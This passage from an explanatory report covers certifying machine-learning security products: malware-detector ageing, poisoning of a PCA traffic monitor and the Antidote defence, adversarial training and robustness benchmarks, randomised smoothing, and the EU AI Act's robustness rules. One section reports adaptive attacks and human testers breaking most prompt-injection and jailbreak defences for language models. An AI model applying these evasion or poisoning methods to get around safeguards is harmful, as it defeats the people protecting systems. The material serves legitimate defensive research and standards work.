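where f(k) is the score in month k and N the number of months. This is close to a plain average. It came to 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network. MaMaDroid decayed fastest. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and then fell behind, so a test soon after release would have picked the wrong product for anyone who planned to keep it for two years.

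Most of the loss was in recall. Over the two years, DREBIN averaged a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.48, missing 3,851 malicious apps and raising 965 false alarms. Customers complain about false alarms but may never learn about malware that got through, so a vendor that relies on complaints will notice this kind of ageing late.

These results seem to conflict with the SE Labs test, in which a frozen Cylance model still stopped nearly everything after two years. But SE Labs tested a commercial model with far more training data against a few notorious Windows malware families, while Pendlebury and colleagues used thousands of Android apps and trained on one year of data. They wanted further experiments before anyone drew conclusions about Windows malware. Detectors probably age at very different rates, so a certificate shouldn't assume a particular rate. It could require a test in which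 every training file is older than every test file, and state how many months the result covers.

### Retraining, labels and drift alarms

Most of the work in retraining is labelling. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several retraining policies on the same apps. Under the policies that require less labelling, developers label only the apps that the classifier is least certain about, a method known as active learning. The table shows the results for DREBIN. The working days are calculated at 80 files a day, an earlier estimate of how many an average company can label by hand.

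| Monthly policy | Apps labelled in two years | Days of labelling | Score (AUT of F₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| Label the most uncertain 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Labelling a small share of the apps helps a lot. Labelling all of them would take more than two years and gains nothing over labelling a quarter. It also never returns DREBIN to the 0.91 it scored on the random split. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), again found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Alternatively, the classifier can quarantine doubtful apps instead of classifying them. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps for someone to inspect.

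Even these figures are probably optimistic. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in December 2016 because antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle. They could therefore retrain each month on settled labels, whereas a company retraining in April has only provisional verdicts on files from March.

The delay also affects monitoring. To detect ageing, the company needs new files with correct labels, because a frozen model will always classify a fixed set of old files the same way. It should then compare the model's performance on the new files with the level it promised. Suppose its analysts label 80 randomly chosen files a day, or 2,400 a month. If 10% are malicious, the month's sample contains about 240 malicious files, which is enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about five percentage points. If only one file in a thousand is malicious, the sample contains two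 or three, which is too few for a useful estimate.

The company also can't just reuse the labels it bought for retraining to measure the detector's overall error rate. Active learning selects the files that are hardest for the model to classify, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the error rate on everything else. A vendor that wants to both improve the detector and measure its error rate has to pay for two kinds of sample.

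Drift alarms are meant to show when a model needs retraining. The most common kind tracks the model's error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that these alarms are of limited use for malware because they need the true labels immediately, and labels usually arrive late. Other alarms need no labels and go off when incoming files no longer resemble the training data, but they can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A new version of Android may set off such an alarm by altering the features of nearly every app, even if recall stays the same. The alarm may also miss a few disguised files because they hardly change the overall pattern.

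A vendor can test whether a drift alarm saves work compared with retraining on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* sets out 400 experiments: 80 without retraining, 80 with retraining at regular intervals, and 240 in which one of three drift detectors triggers retraining. A certifier could ask a vendor to run the same comparison on the vendor's own data and report the accuracy, the number of labels, and the malware missed before each alarm.

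Malware detectors can appear to age partly because attackers are evading them. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise it until nothing detects it. New malware therefore differs from old malware partly because its developers tested it against current detectors, and a schedule for updating detectors based on past drift may be too slow to keep up with them.

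### A network monitor that learned from its attacker

Retraining also exposes a detector to poisoning. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *Antidote* (2009), using a system that detects unusual traffic on a large computer network. They used six months of real traffic from 2004 on Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites in the United States, and simulated the attacks. Nelson's thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives a fuller account.

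The detector receives 54 measurements of traffic every five minutes. These tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. A statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the measurements vary most, and the detector treats the first four as normal. It then splits each new reading into a part that follows the normal directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if

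‖P(x − c)‖² > Q,

where x is the reading, c the average reading, P the operation that removes the normal part, and Q the threshold. Because traffic patterns change, the detector retrains every week on the previous week's data.

The attacker in the study wants to flood a victim with traffic later without setting off the alarm. The preparation works as follows:

1. During a training week, the attacker sends junk traffic, in uneven amounts, along the route that the flood will take.
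2. The unevenness increases the variance of the traffic on that route.
3. At the next retraining, PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance, so one of its normal directions tilts towards the route.
4. When the flood comes, more of it counts as normal and the remainder is smaller.

In a simplified example, a flood has a size of 100, and the alarm goes off when the remainder is longer than 50. If the flood's direction is at 60° to the normal pattern, the remainder is 100 × sin 60°, or about 87, and the detector catches it. If poisoning has reduced the angle to 25°, the remainder is about 42, and the detector misses it.

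Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link raised this to 28% by adding enough junk to increase average traffic on the affected links by 10%. With the same amount of junk, an attacker who knew everything about the network, including its future traffic, could raise it to 38%. No real attacker knows that much, and Nelson included the case to find the limits of the method. When the junk increased average traffic by 20%, even the less informed attack left the detector little better than guessing.

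A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slower version, named after the boiling frog folk tale. The attacker begins with a little junk and increases it by a constant factor each week. Before retraining, the detector discards any readings that its current model classifies as abnormal, but each week's model has already adapted to slightly more junk than the one before. Nelson reports that this can raise the miss rate as high as the faster attacks, with barely noticeable weekly increases in traffic, though it takes longer.

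Comparing traffic with the previous week's is therefore a poor safeguard. If junk starts at 1% of normal traffic and grows by 15% a week, it passes 10% after 17 weeks without ever rising by more than 1.4 percentage points in one week. A comparison with the first week would show the whole increase, but it would also pick up four months of changes in legitimate traffic.

The defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, also called Antidote, makes the learned baseline less sensitive to extreme values. PCA relies on variance, which a few large readings can dominate. Antidote instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a reading from the middle one. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, it stays at 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 40. In principle,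 an attacker would need to control half of the readings to make the median absolute deviation as large as they liked. Extreme values also have less effect on Antidote's alarm threshold.

With the same amount of junk, the attacks succeeded about half as often against Antidote as against the original detector, and without poisoning the two performed almost equally well. That is a real improvement, but half of 28% is still nearly four times the original miss rate. The poisoning schemes were designed to increase variance, which Antidote no longer uses, so the test was easier than one in which a determined attacker adapted to the new method. The main results also come from two consecutive weeks on one network.

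Nelson's thesis describes another defence, which checks a spam filter's training data directly. Attackers who controlled about 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam. The defence trains the filter with and without each suspicious message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on test mail. This stopped a broad range of such attacks, but the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, and the extra training takes a lot of computation. The defence may also reject new kinds of spam from the training data because they differ from the old, which can make the filter go out of date sooner.

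The most direct check for a detector like the one on Abilene is to measure its miss rate. After each retraining, the operator can add simulated floods to recorded traffic and compare the detector's miss rate with that of the original, unpoisoned model. The operator knows the correct answers immediately, having added the floods. A clone of the kind the Oxford proposal describes could provide the miss rate for comparison if it stopped learning before the poisoning began.

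The operator must do this separately for each of the network's 144 routes, because an attacker needs to poison only one. If the miss rate on that route rises from 3.67% to 28% and the others stay the same, the network average rises only to about 3.8%, too little to notice. The average hid weak routes even before any poisoning. Nelson found that a detector trained only on clean traffic was vulnerable to large floods on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles.

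## Experiments on adversarial training and on mathematical proofs of robustness

If a standard made adversarial training compulsory, as the 2019 Oxford proposal recommended, a certifier could read the developers' training code to check that they had trained the model on inputs built to fool it. The certifier would still not know how many disguised files get past the product. Researchers have measured this for many adversarially trained models since 2017, with results ranging from strong resistance to almost none. Much of the difference comes from which attack the developers trained against and which one the testers used.

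### The method step by step

Ordinary training makes a model's average error on its training examples small. Adversarial training tries to make the average error small even after an attacker has altered every example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

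In the formula, x is an input, such as a photograph, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the input. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. "Max" means the largest loss that any allowed change can produce. E is the average of these largest losses over examples drawn from D, the source of the data, and "min" means that the developers look for the θ that makes this average as small as possible. If a photograph has a loss of 0.1 unchanged and 2.3 after the worst allowed change, the average includes the 2.3.

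In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. The developers take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, a program works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It changes all the values a little in the harmful direction, trims anything that goes beyond S, and repeats.
3. The training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images.
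4. The next batch begins. The model is now slightly different, so the program has to search for new alterations.

Most of the computation is in the second step. For colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds of search. Each round needs an extra pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

The developers choose S, the set of allowed changes. In this experiment, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference that is hard to see. Rotating the photograph or covering a corner falls outside S, so the formula provides no guarantee about such changes.

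The search in step 2 finds a bad change, but nobody can be sure it is the worst one, so a near-zero result does not guarantee that no allowed attack works. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and it nearly always ended at about the same loss. This is decent evidence for their conjecture that other attacks would do little better if they used only the same kind of information, though they accepted that rare, much worse changes could exist.

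### Results on images since 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. Their larger network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its errors on these images more than doubled. Under the strongest attack they tried, the adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% correctly. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

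Some of their other networks did much worse. Small networks trained against the strong attack learned only to put every image in the same class. When they used a single round of search in step 2 and allowed large changes, the networks learned to resist that weak attack but had no resistance to stronger ones. In each of these cases, a company could truthfully report that it had used adversarial training.

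Results have improved a good deal since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published models by testing them with the same set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections.

| Collection | Largest change per colour value | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
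|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from 46% to 75%, so the best model still mislabels a quarter of the photographs after changes that most people would not notice. It also mislabels 6.4% of unaltered photographs, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Progress may have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

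That comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was then between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the collection and the allowed change. (About half of these comparisons rely on a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.)

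Even the low end of this range could be a problem for a security product. If a company scans a million files a day and nearly all are harmless, each extra percentage point of false alarms means about 10,000 more alarms a day. A certifier who asks only about attacks will miss the extra false alarms.

A standard can't ensure robustness just by requiring more adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which a model's accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues. In one example, the peak came just after the hundredth pass through the training data. A rule that required a minimum number of passes could therefore make some products less robust.

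### Weak tests and adaptive ones

The figure of 45.8% depends on the attack as well as the model. The same network labelled 56.1% of the images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. All three figures are accurate, and a vendor who could choose the test would presumably advertise the highest.

The ten-point gap is fairly small because this network really was harder to fool. Many other defences only looked strong because their inventors had attacked them badly. RobustBench addresses this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that a large study with AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations it repeated.

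Developers can build a defence that happens to stop a fixed set of attacks but not others. An adaptive attack addresses this problem because it is designed for the particular defence. But RobustBench points out that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". It therefore limits which kinds of model it accepts, runs AutoAttack's four attacks on every accepted model, and updates a model's score if someone finds an attack that does better. This arrangement would suit a standard quite well. Any laboratory could repeat the AutoAttack evaluation, and an expert would design the adaptive attacks, although two experts might get different results.

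Robustness testing needs an expert. In 2017, two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and defences for language models have since done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

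The original evaluations had typically used a fixed collection of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defence. One model trained on examples of attacks let through only 2% of the attacks in a public test set, but an adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a stored list of attacks doesn't generalise. They argue that adversarial training has worked only when it searches for new attacks during training, as in step 2 above, and only against the types of attack it searches for. A law or standard that used only the term "adversarial training" would cover both methods.

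Human testers also found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of tasks, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison was uneven, since it set hundreds of people against one program, and automated attacks may have improved since 2025. Still, a certifier who relied on the automated search alone would have passed some defences that people could break.

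The defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately did not measure how much effort a real criminal would need to break each defence. They think that filters which detect attacks are still useful against unskilled attackers. A success rate on a certificate is therefore hard to interpret unless the certifier also reports what the testers knew, how long they worked and how many attempts they made. Even if capable testers try hard to break a defence and fail, that doesn't prove the defence is sound.

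### Why a program is harder to alter than a photograph

Most of this research uses images, partly because a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. An attacker who alters malware has less freedom, because the altered program must still work.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019) sets out four constraints on realistic alterations. The attacker must have the means to make the change, the malware must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to an analyst, and the change must survive any clean-up before classification. An attacker who hides text in an unused part of a file gains nothing if the security product strips out unused parts first. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes similar rules for network traffic. For example, the average packet size in a record of a connection has to equal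 the total number of bytes divided by the number of packets, so an attacker can't change only one of these figures.

The set S in the formula needs a different definition for malware, because a limit such as "8 out of 255" has no meaning when the model's input is a list of features that a program either has or lacks. Researchers usually limit the number of features that change, and the more careful ones also require that a working program could have the resulting features.

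Realistic adversarial examples are slow to make. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that each one takes over 200 seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an unrealistic one. At 200 seconds each, altering 10,000 malicious apps would take 23 days, and adversarial training needs new alterations on every pass through the data. Bostani and colleagues cut the time to about one second by working out beforehand how each possible change to an app affects its features. A single pass could still take around 15 hours for a neural network. Across all their experiments, training one model took between 4 and 140 hours.

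In 2019 there were good reasons to pick adversarial training for security products. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that only adversarial training didn't perform worse on malware than on images. Bostani and colleagues then tested adversarial training much more thoroughly, with over 1,000 models of Android malware, varying the type of classifier, the features, the data and the attack used for training.

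The most worrying result from Bostani and colleagues comes from a neural network that they hardened with realistic examples from one attack. Compared with the same network without this training, it caught 63.6 percentage points more of the altered malware when tested with the same attack, but only 0.3 points more when tested with a different realistic attack. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model in the first attack and none in the second. Testers often treat an attacker with full knowledge as the worst case, which Bostani and colleagues list among the field's mistaken assumptions. A certifier who made that assumption here would have given the product a good mark.

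Training the same kind of network on unrealistic examples, which could not exist as working apps, protected it more broadly, with gains of 59.3 points against the first attack and 48.4 against the second. With a smaller and denser set of features, however, training on realistic examples from the second attack worked best, with gains of about 85 points against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues conclude that there is no universal recipe.

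The effect of hardening on accuracy for unaltered apps varied just as much. The neural network's F₁ score barely changed, from 88.9 without hardening to 89.7 after one form of it, while a simple linear classifier's score fell from 86.1 to 72.6. In one series of decision trees, raising the number of changes allowed during training from 50 to 55 cut robustness from 58.1% to 18.8%. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the training records, so the certifier has to test the finished model.

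### Attackers with new tricks, and updates that undo the training

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven types of Android malware classifier. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on an established attack and another on a new attack that learns from experience, then tested both sets against both attacks. The new attack succeeded 62.4% of the time against classifiers trained on the older attack, but 9.9% of the time against those trained on the new one. The older attack succeeded 16.3% of the time against classifiers trained on the new attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples, because the older attack tends to produce similar ones each round.

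That is a much better result than Bostani and colleagues' 0.3 points, and it suggests that good adversarial training can protect against attacks it didn't include. But both attacks drew on the same collection of possible changes to an app. McFadden and colleagues also hardened classifiers using only half of the collection. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one who could use the whole collection succeeded against the same classifiers 91.3% of the time. A certificate based on the first figure would have become badly misleading once malware authors learned new ways to modify an app.

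Updates can also remove the protection. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining the classifiers over three years of later apps. The monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps. The first column of results summarises F₁ over time on unaltered apps, and the second summarises how often an attacker with full access to the original classifier succeeded.

| Maintenance | Score on unaltered apps | Successful attacks |
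|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once, then no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining on both new apps and altered ones | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining, which a company must do to keep up with new malware, raised the success rate of attacks from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered apps in each update prevented nearly all of this increase and lowered performance on unaltered apps by less than one point. The figures probably overstate the robustness of every hardened classifier in the table, because the attacker had learned from the original classifiers and did not adapt to the updates. All the apps also came from one Android dataset.

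The third row shows the risk of certificates that report a single number. Judged by attack success alone, it is the best of the five, but its classifier performs badly on undisguised malware.

### Why random tests can't bound an attacker

A vendor might object that all these attacks are unusual and offer a long record of successful tests instead. Statisticians have a handy formula for such a record, known as the rule of three. Suppose the model fails on a share q of cases. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

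(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is nearly −q, so q is about 3/n. With n = 3,000, this gives the earlier 0.1% bound at 95% confidence.

Suppose the vendor tests the detector on 3,000 randomly padded versions of one malicious file, and one in 10,000 such versions gets past it. The chance that the tests find no failures is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, and the vendor's claim of a failure rate below 0.1% is true. But an attacker who has bought a copy of the product can try one version a second and will find one that works in less than three hours on average. The attacker can then send that version to every customer, and the detector will miss it 100% of the time.

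More tests would not fix this. With 30,000 random versions the vendor would probably find the weakness, but another might occur only once in a billion versions, and an attacker who follows the model's scores doesn't need to find it by chance. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network read 99.2% of test images of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack changed the images to target the network's weaknesses.

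### Proofs that cover every allowed change

A mathematical proof can cover all the changes in S, including those that no tester thinks of. For example, a very simple model might have two features, a and b, score each file as 4a − 3b, and block any file that scores 2 or more. The attacker can raise or lower each feature by up to 0.1. A malicious file with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 scores 3.0. The attacker can lower this score the most by reducing a to 0.8 and raising b to 0.3, which gives 3.2 − 0.9 = 2.3. This is still above 2, so the calculation proves, without running any attacks, that the model blocks the file under every allowed change.

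Formal verification can prove that a neural network gives the same label to every input within a given range. A program starts with the range of values that each input can take and calculates the range that each layer can produce, through to the final scores. If the whole range of final scores leads to the same label, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges tend to become too wide because the program assumes that every value can be at its worst at the same time, so it may fail to prove that a robust model is robust. More exact methods avoid this but quickly become slow as networks grow.

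The main international documents on this subject belong to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives an overview of assessment methods. Tamponi and colleagues consider it too generic to guide a developer. In 2025 it was the only international document on robustness that the European bodies had adopted. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a European draft with identical text, completed a review stage in January 2023. Part 3 was still in development in 2025, and Tamponi and colleagues expected it to add tests and metrics. They point out that the series covers only neural networks. A certifier would need another document for the many malware detectors that are linear models or decision trees.

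Another approach gives up on analysing the network and changes how it is used. RobustBench mentions Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an example of work with provable guarantees. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and lets the model label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If the attacker shifts the input slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap so much that the majority can't change. The answer is safe against any shift smaller than

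R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If p is only one half, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 and there is no protection.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates inputs with one label from inputs with another. If the boundary is at distance R from the original input, the noisy input stays on the near side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula.

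For a worked number, take a photograph with colour values from 0 to 1 and noise with σ = 0.5. The defender uses a few noisy copies to guess the winning label, and then labels 1,000 fresh ones. If all 1,000 agree, the rule of three gives a disagreement rate below 0.3%, so p = 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, and

R = 0.5 × 2.75 ≈ 1.37.

Random sampling is valid here because the defender draws the noise and the attacker can't choose it. The radius measures the total change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the attacker could change one completely and leave most of the others unchanged, or change all of them by about 6/255, which is somewhat less than the 8/255 that RobustBench allows for every value.

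Smoothing takes a lot of computation. A product that checks a million events a day would need a billion runs of the model each day to classify 1,000 noisy copies of each event. The noise also makes inputs harder to recognise, so a developer who adds more of it to get a larger radius will usually lose accuracy.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof of this kind shows that the label stays the same near one particular input, but not that the label is correct. A malicious file that the model labels harmless may still have a large proven radius. Developers therefore report the share of test inputs for which the label is both correct and proven stable up to a given radius. Like any other score, this share depends on the test set. The proof also doesn't apply to larger changes or changes of another type. In the Cylance case, the attackers added a great deal of text to each file, which no small radius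 would cover.

Retraining changes the values of θ, which changes the ranges in a formal verification and p in randomised smoothing, so the developers have to repeat the calculation. They can automate this, but not an adaptive attack by human experts. With smoothing, they can also calculate a radius for each new input while the product is in use, if they have enough computing power.

For malware, it may be better to design the model so that robustness is easy to prove. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that the usual assumption of a small change to an input doesn't fit malware, and that developers should deal with adversarial examples when they choose the features. It builds on monotonic detectors, in which increasing any feature can never lower the suspicion score. If padding a file can only add features, no amount of padding can lower the file's score. Skylight's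 trick of adding text from a game would not have worked on such a detector, and its developers could have proved this for any amount of text.

A monotonic detector can't treat any feature as evidence that code is harmless, so it may raise more false alarms. The proof also fails if an attacker can remove a suspicious feature by rewriting the malicious code. Whether attackers can do this depends on how well the experts who designed the features understood attackers' capabilities, which can't be proved mathematically.

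Researchers and standards bodies use the word "certificate" differently. Researchers call a model "certifiably robust" when they have a proof like those above, and they call the radius R a certificate. A vendor can calculate this radius and advertise "certified robustness" without involving an outside body. For standards bodies, a certificate is a statement by an independent organisation, which may not have examined any proofs. The two could work well together, because checking a proof is an unusually objective task for a certifier. But the certifier would also have to check whether S contains the changes that real attackers make, and whether customers are running the model that the proof covers.

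### What a mandate would have to name

A requirement for adversarial training must first specify a threat model to be useful. For an Android malware detector, the threat model might assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and can add up to 100 features to a malicious app, as long as the app still works. Because of Bostani and colleagues' result, the threat model should also include an attacker who knows nothing about the detector.

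A standard could also set the strength of the attack by naming a fixed set of attacks and a number of attempts per file, then giving independent testers a stated number of working days to design their own. At least one attack should stay secret until the test. If vendors know every attack in advance, they can train on exactly those, and the certifier may measure only the 63.6 points and miss the 0.3.

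The minimum requirements must also cover ordinary performance, because a detector that blocks everything resists every attack. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that accepts only detectors that raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps. The organisers then measure how much malware each detector catches when the attacker changes 0, 25, 50 and 100 features, and the detection rate at 100 changes decides the winner. A standard could use the same procedure and require, for illustration, detection rates of 90% at 0 changes and 70% at 100. The actual thresholds would have to reflect the harm that a missed file can do, and the best available products might not meet them.

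Given such a result, the standard may not need to require adversarial training. A company with a monotonic detector might pass without it, and a company with a linear model might do better to avoid it. The best argument for keeping the requirement is that even a good test covers only some attacks, and adversarial training may help against a few of the others. But the experiments on malware make that benefit look too unreliable to justify requiring the method of every company.

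Finally, the standard must specify when a test result expires. Each retrained version needs a new test, because ordinary retraining can weaken the protection. An unchanged version also needs a new test once attackers have learned a new way to alter files, which raised their success rate from 8.7% to 91.3% in McFadden and colleagues' experiment. The vendor and the certifier can't count on hearing about new methods promptly, so the certificate should also include a fixed date for the next test.

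## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those that keep learning

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to protect the systems against errors and attacks. It has special rules for systems that keep learning after sale. But the Act does not set detection rates, attack strengths or retest dates. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details, but nearly all of them are late, which is partly why the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

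### Which security products count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of product law. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include scoring exams, sorting job applications and serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. European Commission guidance adds that the law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

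Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as those that monitor water pressure. The recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a water company's malware scanner is normally not high-risk under Annex III. Oddly, this means the Act's duties on poisoned data and adversarial examples don't apply to many of the systems that attackers have the most reason to target in these ways.

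Still, a security company shouldn't rely too heavily on the recital. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding like its articles, and the word "solely" leaves out products with another function, such as a program that both detects intruders and shuts down pumps. The 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also added a rule to Article 6 that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The rule is mainly meant to limit a new exemption for convenience features, but its wording is general enough that it might also cover an intrusion detector that could wrongly block an operator's command to close a valve.

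Product law once seemed likely to bring more AI systems into the high-risk class. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on a Commission document about the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on wireless products. Under the Commission's interpretation, AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices would be high-risk. The Digital Omnibus has probably ruled out many of these additions. A product no longer qualifies under product law if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

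Annex III also covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so security software that scores staff as possible insider threats could be high-risk. For most other security products, the Act's robustness rules are at best a model that buyers can copy into their contracts.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The rules are in Article 15. For example, a company might sell water utilities a system that learns the normal pressure in each district and warns staff when a pipe may have burst, or when pressure falls so low that dirty water could seep in. Every week, the system updates what it treats as normal. It would be high-risk because it protects health and is a safety component in the supply of water.

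Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the lifecycle. It does not define "appropriate" or "consistent". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which covers another high-risk use, includes a checklist on which providers state the numerical threshold that their level of robustness corresponds to. For now, each provider has to choose that threshold.

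Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) suggest in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that low variance over time could count as consistent performance. But variance alone doesn't distinguish performance that fluctuates from performance that steadily declines. Suppose one pressure monitor alternates monthly between catching 88% and 95% of bursts, while another starts at 97% and loses a percentage point every month until it reaches 86%. Over the year, both average 91.5% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, although only the second is getting worse. Low variance also doesn't mean good performance, since a monitor that caught exactly 40% of bursts every month would have no variance.

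Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It refers to cybersecurity only indirectly, through that last phrase.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. The provider chooses the metrics, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", the selection of a metric that makes a system look stable. Suppose the monitor classifies 10,000 hourly readings, 100 of them from bursts, and always raises 100 false alarms. If ageing sensors reduce the bursts it detects from 95 to 60, its accuracy falls only from 98.95% to 98.6%, while its recall falls by 35 percentage points.

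Paragraph 4 requires the provider to make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. For the pressure monitor, these include dead sensors, wrong clocks and lost radio links. The provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to meet this requirement. Buscemi and colleagues list a suitable test, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic environment and observe how the system responds.

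Nolte and colleagues read the Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" as an explanation of what "appropriate" means for robustness. They interpret it alongside other articles that let the provider consider the system's purpose and the state of the art and accept some remaining risk. On this reading, the provider doesn't have to adopt every available safeguard regardless of cost, as the phrase would require if taken literally. However, the required level of robustness rises as the state of the art improves, so the provider has to revisit its choice of safeguards after release.

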